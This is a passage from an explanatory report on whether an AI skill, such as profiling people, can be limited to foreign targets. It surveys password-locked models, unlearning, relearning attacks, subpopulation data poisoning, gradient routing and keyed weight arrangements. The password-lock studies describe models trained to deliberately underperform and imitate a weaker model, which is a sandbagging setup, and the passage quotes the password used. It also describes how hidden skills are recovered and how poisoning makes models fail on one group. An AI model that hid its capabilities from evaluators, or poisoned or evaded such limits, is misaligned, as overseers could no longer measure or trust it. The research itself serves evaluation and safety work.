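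A retraining test needs a control like the network trained from scratch. The original method had only hidden the skill, since its network did far better on the forbidden task after retraining than a network trained from scratch. SOPHON's network did much worse than one trained from scratch, so in this test SOPHON did more than hide an intact skill.

Deng and colleagues also applied SOPHON to an image generator, with celebrity faces as the forbidden domain. After retraining on faces, the protected generator had an error of 0.705, compared with 0.479 for one trained from scratch. The protection covered all faces, and the researchers did not try to permit some groups of people and forbid others.

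### How well the barriers hold

Hong and colleagues ran the same tests on five of these methods: the original and SOPHON, plus three later ones, CUTI-domain, H-NTL and CUPI-domain. The figures below are accuracies on forbidden images for one pair of photograph collections, where a network with ordinary training scored 65.7 percent. The retraining data was a tenth the size of the training set, and each column gives the best result among the techniques they tried.

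| Method | Before retraining | Ordinary retraining on permitted images | Purpose-built retraining on permitted images | Retraining on labelled forbidden images | Retraining on unlabelled forbidden images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 9.9% | 10.0% | 44.3% | 37.8% | 52.8% |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7% | 10.9% | 61.0% | 15.9% | 63.8% |
| H-NTL | 9.9% | 16.2% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 42.1% |
| SOPHON | 24.8% | 38.1% | 60.1% | 72.9% | 56.7% |
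| CUPI-domain | 11.3% | 11.4% | 60.6% | 58.4% | 43.6% |

Each of the five barriers failed under at least one kind of retraining, which restored accuracy on the forbidden images to at least 80 percent of the ordinary network's. The results for retraining on permitted images are especially discouraging for a population limit, because someone who wanted to use a foreign-only model on Americans might need only foreign data. However, ordinary retraining on permitted images did little damage to most of the barriers, so an agency that kept updating its model on foreign data would be less likely to break the limit by accident.

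With retraining, SOPHON's accuracy on the forbidden images rose to 72.9 percent in this benchmark, but to no more than 15.2 percent in the main test by Deng and colleagues. Deng's team also tried a network from the same family as the benchmark's, and it reached only 18.0 percent, so the choice of network probably doesn't explain the gap. The choice of domains may explain it, because the benchmark's two collections show nearly the same ten kinds of animals and vehicles, whereas the permitted images in the original test mostly showed other things, such as churches and parachutes. It is plausibly harder to keep a network's accuracy low in one domain when it needs almost the same skill for the other. Even before retraining, SOPHON's accuracy on the benchmark's permitted images was only 69.5 percent, compared with 88.2 percent for ordinary training.

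The other methods also did worse on more complex images than on digits with different backgrounds, which are an unusually easy case. On a collection of household and office objects in several visual styles, the original method barely reduced forbidden accuracy, from 36.9 to 32.4 percent. On a larger collection with hundreds of categories, the main problem was instead the loss of permitted accuracy, which fell from 45.6 percent to 7.6 percent with the original method, 0.8 percent with CUPI-domain, and 33.3 percent with H-NTL.

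### From images to people

There is little evidence on human populations. Wang and colleagues suggested that a company could train a recommendation system on adults' data and stop it from working for teenagers, but they did not test this. Ten of the 11 methods that Hong and colleagues surveyed are for images, and the other is for classifying text. They argue that the same approach could keep language models from learning to answer harmful requests, but that again would limit the kind of request rather than the target.

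Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied how tampering with training data could make a classifier fail on one group of people while it worked normally on the rest. In a test of classifying faces as male or female, accuracy for one group defined by race and age fell by 40 percentage points. The attack generally worked better on groups defined by similarity in a network's own features, for which accuracy fell by as much as 55.6 points. The easiest groups to single out are therefore often ones without a name, and nationality is a legal category that need not match any cluster in a network's features.

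In *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024), accuracy for a group that made up about 3 percent of the training data fell by up to 80 points on records that listed each person's ethnicity, sex and education. It fell by about 35 points on internet comments and 25 on photographs of faces. Gupta and colleagues think the drops differ because the records state group membership outright, the comments contain telltale words, and a network has to infer the groups from a face. If so, it would be easy to train a model to work for only one nationality on a spreadsheet with a citizenship column, and much harder on a batch of intercepted messages.

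They also found that larger networks were better at treating a group separately. When they targeted a group of 314 harmless comments related to Buddhists, accuracy fell by 2 points in the smallest language model and 82 points in a larger one. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so a modern one might learn much finer distinctions. Accuracy on the very smallest groups hardly fell in any model, apparently because the networks memorised the altered examples without applying them to the rest of the group.

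However, a large fall in accuracy on a yes-or-no question is poor evidence of lost ability. Suppose a classifier's accuracy for a group falls from 85 percent to 5 percent. Anyone who knows that a person belongs to the group can reverse the classifier's answer and be right 95 percent of the time. The classifier must still be picking up the relevant information to be wrong so consistently. If it had lost the ability, its answers would look like guesses, as with the digits, and reversing them would not help.

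None of these experiments produced a language model that analyses one human population well and another badly. Dubiński and colleagues' language models behaved differently depending on topic or format, and Shen's model followed written permissions. The models that failed on groups of people were small classifiers.

### When the populations overlap

Suppose a developer wants a model that succeeds on 90 percent of foreign messages and 10 percent of American ones. The theory described earlier puts a condition on this. If the same message would call for the same analysis whoever wrote it, accuracy on the two populations can't differ by more than the distance between them, so the distance here must be at least 0.8. The distance also determines how well anyone could tell the two kinds of message apart:

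best possible accuracy at telling them apart = (1 + distance) / 2

Assuming equal numbers of foreign and American inputs, a distance of 0.8 means that an ideal observer could tell from a single input alone which group it came from 90 percent of the time. The developer's model can exist only if the inputs are that easy to tell apart. A weaker limit, with 90 percent success on foreigners and 50 percent on Americans, still requires inputs that an ideal observer could classify correctly 70 percent of the time. No choice of loss function can remove this requirement, because a model has to treat identical inputs the same way.

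Plain and varied backgrounds easily meet the condition, and two populations that write in different languages might too. Nationalities that share a language often don't, since a text containing only "running late, start without me" could come from anybody. Faces are a worse problem, because a photograph may suggest ancestry but doesn't show citizenship. A gate based on appearance would fail on some of the foreigners it was meant to cover and work on many of the Americans it was meant to protect, particularly those whose families came from the target country. Topic is just as unreliable, because people discuss wars and elections in countries other than their own.

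Longer inputs help, since a year of somebody's messages contains many more clues than a single message. An operator could also label each request with the target's nationality. The two kinds of input would then always differ, and a model could learn to fail whenever the label was "American". But a user who wanted to analyse an American could get around the limit by writing "foreign" instead.

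## Whether a suppressed capability is gone

An operator could stop users from relabelling Americans as foreigners by keeping the label secret. Its software would add a secret code to each approved request, and the model would perform well only when the code was present. Researchers have trained models with this kind of gate to measure how well testers can bring out a skill that a model has but doesn't show. Their results are a guide to what might happen when someone fine-tunes a model with a built-in target limit.

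### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed at the start and end of the prompt. Most of the training examples with weak answers contained a wrong password, so the models had to learn the right one and couldn't just react to any odd sentence. For programming problems, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights learned to imitate answers from Pythia-1B, a model about a seventh its size.

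The researchers locked models on programming, competition mathematics, finding mistakes in code, a toy task and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers to prompts without the password. On tasks with long answers, one example often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Performance on finding mistakes in code improved quickly but stayed well below its level with the password. Examples from a weaker model, which were often wrong, restored less performance on every task, however many the researchers used.

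The training examples did not have to cover every kind of locked problem. After training on 512 examples from one branch of mathematics or one level of difficulty, a model usually did as well on the other problems as if it had trained on all kinds. When one lock covered both programming and mathematics, training on examples from one also restored the other. On MMLU, the benefit varied by subject.

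Even when each subject had its own password, training on one subject, such as biology, usually unlocked others, such as law. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that giving correct answers in general remains a more prominent option for the model than giving correct answers in one subject. The separate locks were also weaker from the start, since these models did better without the password and worse with it than models with a single password.

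A foreign-only model is like a password-locked model, with signs of a foreign target serving as the password. Fine-tuning the model on good analyses of a few Americans' text messages might therefore restore its ability to analyse Americans' emails. If the developer had locked the capability separately for Americans and for Britons, training on examples about one group might unlock it for both.

In a variation fairly close to this situation, Greenblatt and colleagues used language and format instead of a password. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems well in English with standard notation, and badly in Spanish with a plainer notation. A few correct Spanish solutions were enough to restore good performance in Spanish, although the model had seen none while it was being trained to behave this way.

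Extending these results from passwords to targets is still an inference, because none of the locks depended on who a text was about. A mathematics problem has the same solution in Spanish, but an American's messages may require knowledge that a foreigner's do not. The model would also have to infer the target from clues scattered through the text, which might make the lock easier or harder to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues add that locking included training on strong answers, which may have made the hidden skill unusually easy to recover. In the toy task, models that learned the lock from the beginning of their training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned it through fine-tuning, though the number was still small.

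### When fine-tuning finds too little

More recent evidence makes fine-tuning look less dependable for finding hidden skills. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tested Mistral models with a skill hidden either by a password or by Circuit Breakers, which disrupts a model's processing of unwanted requests. The table gives the models' accuracy after four attempts to bring the skill back. "Instruct" models are "base" models with extra training to follow instructions.

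| Attempt | Password, base | Password, instruct | Circuit Breakers, base | Circuit Breakers, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning an adapter | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| The paper's own change to the weights | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

For the password-locked models, five examples in the prompt restored the suppressed skill far better than fine-tuning did, and the fine-tuning results varied widely between trials. With Circuit Breakers on the base model, fine-tuning worked far better than prompting. A tester who used only one method would have badly underestimated what at least one of these models could do. When retraining fails to restore a skill, the tester may just have retrained the model badly.

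Greenblatt and colleagues found a similar weakness when they had no correct examples and could only score the model's own attempts. Rewarding the good attempts restored most of the model's programming performance. This worked much less well on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, because the locked model almost never produced a correct solution to reward.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes measuring how many bits of task-relevant information training stores in a model's weights. Training may need very little data and computing power to uncover an existing skill, but it must supply more information to teach a new one. The two cases can look identical before any training because the model fails at the task in both.

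### Unlearning and the retraining test

Unlearning is supposed to remove a skill, unlike a password lock, which hides it on purpose. The methods described earlier make unwanted answers less probable or disrupt the internal activity behind them. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of research up to mid-2026, also covers methods that estimate how particular training examples shaped the weights and try to subtract their influence, and others that confine the change to an adapter or to selected weights. The survey distinguishes three levels of success. At the lowest, the model stops giving the answer. At the next, its internal representation of the answer weakens, and at the highest it becomes equivalent to a model retrained without the data to be unlearned. None of the methods in the survey reaches the highest level.

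Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has to forget whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. If unlearning has really removed it, the weights would have come out the same, apart from chance, in a world where the answer was 1949. In symbols,

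I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the right answer, U(θ) is the model's weights after unlearning, and I is the mutual information, or how much knowing one reveals about the other.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with a retraining test. They collect independent facts, meaning that knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the rest. They make the model unlearn all of them, retrain it on four fifths, and test it on the remaining fifth. If it gets those right, the retraining can't have taught them, so the information must still have been in the weights.

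They mainly used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing, and measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method tested, as long as the unlearning had not done much damage to the model's other knowledge. Lucky guesses inflate this rate, though. If the original model scores 60 percent on four-option questions, a rate of 88 percent means a score of about 53 percent, but guessing alone would give a score of 25 percent and a rate of 42 percent. Measured from that 25 percent baseline, the unlearned model has recovered about 80 percent of the lost knowledge.

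The results also suggest that facts learned in an extra round of fine-tuning are harder to recover than facts from pretraining. Experiments with invented authors teach the facts by fine-tuning, so they may make unlearning look more robust than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

Retraining can restore a capability that prompts cannot. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning lowered the accuracy of the model Yi-6B on the forgotten material from 78.9 percent to zero. Neither various prompts nor storing the weights at lower precision reversed this, but retraining raised accuracy to 78.2 percent.

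Retraining can partly restore a suppressed capability even when the data contains none of the forgotten material. *BLUR* (2025), a set of tests for unlearning, found that even harmless data partly reversed the effect, and that data overlapping more with the forgotten material reversed it more. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) suggests that similar sentence structure contributes to this recovery. In the image tests described earlier, ordinary retraining on permitted data did little damage to most of the barriers. The barrier in a foreign-only language model might hold up less well, since reports on foreigners have much the same structure as reports on Americans.

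### Claims of lasting removal

In February 2026, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, reported that none of the three methods they tested withstood fine-tuning. One was their own, K-FADE, which tries to change a model's behaviour on the unwanted material and as little as possible elsewhere. Each step has the form

new weights = old weights + η G⁻¹ g

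Here g is the direction that raises the error on the unwanted material fastest, and η is the step size. G measures how strongly changes to the weights would alter the model's other outputs, so multiplying by its inverse shrinks the changes that would damage those outputs most.

WMDP is a multiple-choice test whose questions stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking. All three methods lowered the biology score of a model with 7 billion weights from 64 percent to about 30 percent, close to guessing. Fine-tuning for 200 steps then restored nearly all of the lost performance. General encyclopedia text was enough to restore the models unlearned with the two older methods. K-FADE held up best against such text but not against harmless biology papers.

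McKinney and colleagues could also save the change that K-FADE unlearning made to the model's weights and add it again after someone fine-tuned the model, which suppressed the knowledge a second time. This could help a company that sells fine-tuning, provided it keeps the weights to itself.

Sondej and Yang (2025) report much more durable results in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. They attribute the usual failure of unlearning to damage to general performance. When they made a model less likely to say that the capital of France is Paris, the same update weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84 percent as strongly. The update therefore mostly changed general mechanisms for sentences of this kind. Retraining on almost any similar text restores those mechanisms, and the forgotten fact along with them.

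To test this explanation, they followed 50 unlearning runs and noted when the error on material the model was meant to keep had risen by 0.1 percent. Retraining could reverse only the unlearning that happened after that point. Deeb and Roger had accepted a drop of up to 5 percent in accuracy on such material, which might explain why so little of their unlearning lasted.

CIR avoids the damage by identifying patterns of internal activity common to many texts and removing them from the calculation before each update. What remains is more specific to the fact. Sondej and Yang report that, after retraining, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times that of the best older method for biology and 30 times for hacking. These ratios exaggerate CIR's advantage because the older methods' reductions were close to zero.

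Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, published in May 2026, offer a related explanation. They split a model's internal activity into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activity varies along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variation and are common to many texts, while a long tail of minor ones carries more specific detail. Ordinary unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90 percent of that change. In their simplified analysis, the share of the change that retraining reverses along component k is about

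1 − e^(−c σ_k² T)

where σ_k² is the variance along the component, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If retraining reverses 95 percent of the change along one component, it reverses only about 3 percent along another with a hundredth of the variance. Their method, MCU, removes the dominant components from the unlearning objective so that the changes fall mostly on the minor ones.

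MCU was tested together with CIR on Llama 3.1. The table shows accuracy after unlearning and again after retraining on other facts from the same subject. All the methods build on MLP Breaking, Sondej and Yang's technique for making certain layers' output unlike the original.

| Method | Hacking | Biology | Dates of 20th-century events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
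| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8% | 29.9 → 58.8% | 27.0 → 51.5% |
| With CIR | 20.2 → 37.2% | 22.1 → 29.7% | 32.7 → 39.4% |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9 → 31.6% | 22.8 → 26.4% | 25.9 → 30.9% |

These figures support Sondej and Yang's claim for biology, where CIR alone kept the score within five points of guessing. For hacking, the model with CIR recovered over a third of its lost knowledge, with guessing as the baseline, and adding MCU cut this to about a fifth. MCU did little without CIR. Adding it to RMU, the method that disrupts internal representations, lowered the hacking score after retraining only from 54.6 to 53.9 percent.

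The February finding doesn't contradict these results, because McKinney and colleagues tested neither CIR nor MCU. It partly fits the explanation from damage, since K-FADE, of the three methods they tested, changed the model's ordinary answers least and best withstood retraining on encyclopedia text. But three methods are few, and the tests of CIR were small too. Sondej and Yang's main comparison used 112 biology questions and measured recovery on a fifth of them. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) also describes its results as almost irreversible, yet in one of its tests, retraining on well-known facts raised a measure of the forgotten knowledge to 58 percent.

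Such methods face a bigger obstacle when used for a population limit. Their effects last because they leave intact whatever the unwanted material shares with other material. They might therefore remove a model's knowledge of American slang, place names and institutions, but not the general skill it also uses on foreigners. If the developer damaged that skill instead, retraining on foreign messages would probably repair it for everyone. Sondej and Yang make a similar point about tendencies such as deceptiveness, which often rely on common patterns that CIR is designed to spare.

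### Uncovering a skill or teaching it again

A skill that returns after retraining may have been there all along, or the retraining may have taught it again. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some tests reteach the skill, because they put a lot of new information into the model. They recommend tests that add as little information as possible.

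Even with independent facts, retraining can teach a model how to do well on the test. Sondej and Yang found that the correct answer was the longest option in 52 percent of the hacking questions where retraining raised accuracy, compared with 14 percent of the others. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore have been better guessing. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports that only 40 to 47 percent of recovered answers seemed genuine when someone read them. The rest contained contradictory reasoning or became nonsense.

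A developer who doesn't also test the permitted population could make the opposite error and mistake a broken model for one with a robust limit. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a model unlearned with RMU regained 27 points of accuracy after modest retraining, while some other models regained little because unlearning had wrecked their general behaviour.

It is easier to tell whether a model has lost a capability by comparing it with a model that was never trained on the relevant data. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for image classifiers that had unlearned particular training images. Fine-tuning on only the other images raised accuracy on the forgotten ones from about 50 percent to nearly 100 percent. For a classifier trained from scratch without the forgotten images, accuracy stayed at 50 percent, so the unlearned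 classifiers must have kept something about those images.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) tested whether a model can behave exactly as if it had never learned a skill and still retain it. The researchers trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a control on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the control's outputs in both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. Judging by its outputs, the bilingual model seemed to have lost its Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the control did.

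A network with random starting weights, trained to imitate the control, learned Korean at about the control's pace. Its outputs were nearly the same as the bilingual model's, so the bilingual model's advantage came from its old weights. The result was similar in arithmetic, where the skills to keep were addition and subtraction and the skills to remove were multiplication and division.

This points to a better way of removing a skill. A developer can suppress it by ordinary unlearning and then train a fresh network to imitate the result, a process known as distillation. In several of Lee and colleagues' tests, the new network resisted relearning almost as well as a model that had never seen the data. (Leaving the data out from the start is the more direct solution, but someone has to find all of it.) To save computing power, they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the old weights:

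starting weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α β × random noise

A larger α erases more of the old model and makes the skill harder to recover, but repairing the rest takes longer. At its strongest, this version matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data while using 60 to 80 percent as much computation. On Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion weights, it lowered the general-knowledge score by about 5 percent and did not clearly offer a better trade-off than other methods. The researchers suspect that they had too little training data to repair the model fully.

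Comparison with a control doesn't always reveal a hidden skill. *UNO* (2025) retrained image generators that had unlearned one kind of picture. The generators of handwritten digits then produced fewer of the forgotten pictures than a control that had never seen any, but the generators of celebrity photographs produced more. A model that learns more slowly than the control hasn't necessarily lost the skill more completely, because unlearning may have left an obstacle to learning it again.

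### What a control could show about a target limit

Most of these experiments removed facts, images or a whole language. It would be harder to test whether limiting a skill to certain targets had removed it for everyone else. Deeb and Roger could rule out that retraining had taught the model the answers because the facts they used were independent of each other. They excluded questions that tested skills because those are not independent, and examples of how to profile one American do teach a model something about profiling another. To judge whether a model limited to profiling foreigners still has the skill to profile Americans, a developer would need a control model with the same training on foreigners and none on Americans. Few general models could meet that condition because so much pretraining text is by or about Americans.

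If the foreign-only model learned to profile Americans faster than such a control, it had probably kept something specific to them. But the control might also learn very quickly, because it would already be good at profiling foreigners. The developer could then truthfully say that the foreign-only model had kept nothing specific to Americans, even though anyone with the weights could teach it to profile them with a few examples.

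Distillation wouldn't solve this problem, because a new network trained on a teacher's analyses of foreigners will learn whatever those analyses teach about people in general. This differs from a capability like Korean, which a new network won't have if it is never taught the language.

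## Keeping a capability in a separable part of the model

With data filtering, developers leave unwanted material out of the training data so that the model never learns the skill and they have nothing to suppress afterwards. Several newer designs let the model learn the material but keep it in a separate set of weights, which the developer can erase before release or switch on for selected customers. In tests, filtering and some of these designs withstood retraining much better than unlearning did. Researchers have used the designs to separate subjects, languages and users, but not target populations.

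### Leaving the material out

Pretraining data is too large for people to read, so developers rely on classifiers to find the documents to leave out. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98 percent of the relevant documents. More than half of what it flagged was harmless, and using it meant discarding over 8 percent of the training data. A classifier that flagged fewer documents would discard less harmless text but miss more hazardous material, some of which appears in otherwise harmless documents.

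Filtering also produces only one version of the model, so a company that wants to offer virology to a vaccine laboratory and withhold it from everyone else has to train two. And a filtered model can still use information in a prompt, so a user who has the missing material can paste it in.

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large open-weight model (anyone can download its weights). According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the simulated tasks the model practises on, while keeping general coding skills. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that, on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the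 released model solved 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent.

So the score rose by 47.7 points with the cuts, and would have risen by 57.2 without them. About five sixths of the improvement in hacking came from training on data that Moonshot did not regard as hacking data. The cuts look somewhat more effective when measured by failures, because they doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent.

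One likely reason is that exploiting a flaw takes much the same skill as finding and repairing it, so ordinary programming practice helps with both. Another is that the cuts probably came too late to affect what Kimi K3 had already learned, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with much more training. The classifier may also have missed some material. We can't tell from the scores alone how much each of these contributed.

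Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that extend the frontier of hacking ability. Moonshot reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent, so K3.1 Pro arguably met that aim. But it can still hack, and far better than its predecessor could.

### Steering each example to its own weights

Selective gradient masking, which Shilov and colleagues introduced in December 2025, addresses the problem of missing labels. It is a form of gradient routing, a technique that controls which weights each training example can change. Before training, the developer reserves a few attention heads and neurons in every layer for the unwanted material (in one experiment, one of 32 heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons). The developer can later remove the reserved weights and keep the rest.

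The developer then sorts the training data into three groups, and the training program handles each differently.

| Training data | How the model runs | Removable weights | Permanent weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Normally | Change | Stay fixed |
| Labelled as wanted | With the removable weights at zero | Stay fixed | Change |
| Unlabelled | Normally | Change | Change |

For an unwanted text, the program calculates the gradient for every weight as usual, then sets the gradients for the permanent weights to zero, so that the text changes only the removable weights. For a wanted text, the program sets the removable weights to zero before running the model, which trains the permanent weights to work without them. After training, the developer permanently sets the removable weights to zero. The developer can also keep a complete copy for trusted users, so a single training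 run can produce two models.

Once the labelled examples have made the removable weights good at the unwanted material, similar examples without labels mostly adjust those same weights and have less effect on the rest of the model. Researchers call this absorption, and it is the method's main advantage over filtering, where every example that the classifier misses trains the whole model.

Shilov and colleagues measured the effect by removing Spanish from a model with 64 million weights that had trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they erased the removable weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, so the equivalent of less than 1 percent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the permanent weights. Leakage stayed at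 or below 2 percent with up to 40 percent of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was higher in smaller models.

This also made the model's English somewhat worse. In a run with 1 percent of the Spanish unlabelled, its English was about as good as that of a filtered model four fifths of the way through training.

In a harder test, the researchers removed biology from a model with 254 million weights that had trained on the English Wikipedia. The labels came from a real classifier, and the subject had no clear boundary, since articles on medicine or chemistry contain plenty of biology. The researchers compared their method, selective masking, with a weak filter that left out only the biology articles and a strict one that also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. Selective masking removed more biology than either filter and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict one.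 It needed about 5 percent more computing than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

They then retrained each model on an even mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model.

| How the researchers removed biology | Biology text needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens |
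| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

The masked model took as long to relearn biology as the filtered models, which serve as controls, so it had apparently kept no knowledge that sped up relearning. All three needed a large share of the original material, which contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The masked model's slightly worse general performance probably explains part of its slowness. When the researchers compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match that performance, it finished relearning about as fast as the weakly filtered one.

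These models are too small to do anything dangerous, so the results concern how well they predict text.

### One module for each subject

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues extended gradient routing to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds small blocks of neurons to each layer beside the main block, or core. With four subjects, the combined output for an input x is

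output = core(x) + m₁ module₁(x) + m₂ module₂(x) + m₃ module₃(x) + m₄ module₄(x)

where each m is 1 if the operator has switched that module on and 0 if not.

When the training program reaches a virology paper, it runs the core and the virology module together. The module always learns from the paper, and the core learns from it some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Letting the core learn from these papers more often makes the complete model better at virology, but the core then retains more virology knowledge when the operator switches the module off. On general text, the core always learns, and the program sometimes switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without one.

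The main experiment covered four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each subject had only about 40 million tokens of text. With a subject's module on, the model predicted that subject about as well as an ordinary model. With the module off, it did about as badly as a model trained on filtered data and was about as hard to retrain. Retraining restored most of what an unlearned model had lost.

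One GRAM model replaced five filtered models and took a fifth as much training as all five together. The operator could switch on any of 16 combinations of its modules. The maker can also restore a capability at any time by switching its module back on. If a government demanded a forbidden skill, a company with a GRAM model could supply it at once, while a company with a filtered model would first have to train the model to have that skill.

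The labels matter as much here as in the Wikipedia test. Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment with half of the labels missing and measured how much ability remained in the subjects they had meant to remove. On their compute-ratio scale, where 1 is an ordinary model and lower means better removal, GRAM scored 0.60 and filtering scored 0.85. The filtered model had learned from the unlabelled papers, while GRAM's modules seem to have absorbed much of the content of those papers.

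GRAM also worked in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and removal became more thorough as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model's progress on any subject comes mostly from learning how language works in general, which it can do without seeing that subject. A large model has already learned this, so more of its progress depends on material specific to the subject. But the ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size, so a larger model can score lower and still be more capable in the removed subject than a smaller one, much as K3.1 Pro with its cuts is better at hacking than K3.

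### An adapter for each mission

A simpler design is to train the base model on general text only and then add one LoRA adapter per subject. An intelligence agency could similarly have one adapter per mission. Roland and colleagues found that when the labels were complete, subject adapters worked about as well as GRAM across all the model sizes tested. The conditions favoured adapters, since each had only a little material to learn and a short phase of training.

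Adapters did worse when the researchers switched on all four together, because they interfered with one another in a way that GRAM's modules did not. With half the labels missing, the adapters scored 0.85, the same as filtering. The base model had learned from the unlabelled papers, and detaching an adapter could not remove that knowledge.

The good results therefore depend on a base model that never saw the restricted subject. An agency that adds an adapter to a finished commercial model does not have such a base. Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, built a careful version of this arrangement and are explicit about its limits. They started with mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many small blocks, called experts. They froze each model, added private experts to two layers, and trained only the private experts, on examples of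 using software tools. A trusted signal about the user's authorisation determines whether a request can reach the private experts, and nothing in the prompt can change that signal.

In tests, the gate stopped all 96 unauthorised or malformed requests from reaching a private expert, including some that imitated administrators or tried to override the rules. With an ordinary adapter behind a similar gate, a small amount of the adapter's computation still ran for unauthorised users. The private experts raised the success rate on a test of tool use from 50.7 to 72.0 percent, but made almost no difference on another test.

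But an unauthorised user still had a model that succeeded 50.7 percent of the time. Huang and Singh point out that the public model may have the same capability as the private experts, even if a user can't access those experts. If an agency added private experts for foreign intelligence to a general model, its auditors could prove that those experts had not run on an American's messages, but the rest of the model could still have summarised the messages.

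### A secret arrangement of the weights

All these designs protect a capability only while somebody keeps the extra weights from users. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, June 2026) introduces Tiered Language Models, which aim to restrict part of what a model can do even when every weight is published. These models work differently when someone rearranges about 5 percent of the weights using a secret key. The key is a list of swaps, each of which exchanges two attention heads or two neurons between layers.

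Rearranging an ordinary model this way would ruin it, so the researchers train for both arrangements from the start:

1. In pretraining, the model learns general English text in both the public and the secret arrangement. The movable weights learn only from the secret one. The public version has no control over those weights, so it learns to rely on the others.
2. In fine-tuning, the other weights stay fixed and the movable ones learn the restricted material in the secret arrangement. A penalty discourages any change in the public version's predictions.

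El Feghali and colleagues taught Spanish to a model with 650 million weights in this way. The secret arrangement steadily improved at Spanish, while the public one got no better at Spanish and kept its English. A smaller model learned 400 invented biographies and could recall all of them with the key and none without it. Training both arrangements together can take as little as 5 percent more computing than ordinary pretraining. The larger model's key takes up about 13 kilobytes, while an adapter with similar performance would take up 11 megabytes.

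They also tried to break the lock by retraining the public version on half of the biographies, a method that easily opens a password-locked model, and then asking about the other half. After 100 passes through the data, the retrained model recalled none of the other half, the same result as for a model that had never learned any biographies. Random fragments of the key were almost useless until they covered more than 90 percent of the swaps. However, the movable weights differ slightly in size from the others, which a cleverer attack might exploit, and the researchers offer no proof of security.

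These attacks targeted independent facts. El Feghali and colleagues didn't measure how quickly the public version would learn Spanish from ordinary Spanish text. That matters because locking a general skill is of little value if anyone can quickly teach it to the model again.

They also built a model with three keys. The first unlocks German, the second German and Turkish, and the third German, Turkish and Spanish. A key controls which users can read Spanish with the model, and those users can read Spanish written by anyone.

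### A privilege level for each user

In computer security, the principle of least privilege gives each user only the access that a job requires. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, applied it to the inside of a language model, defining privilege as the computation that a request can reach. They replace a table of weights W with a sum of simple tables in a fixed order and let the operator decide how many to use:

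W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

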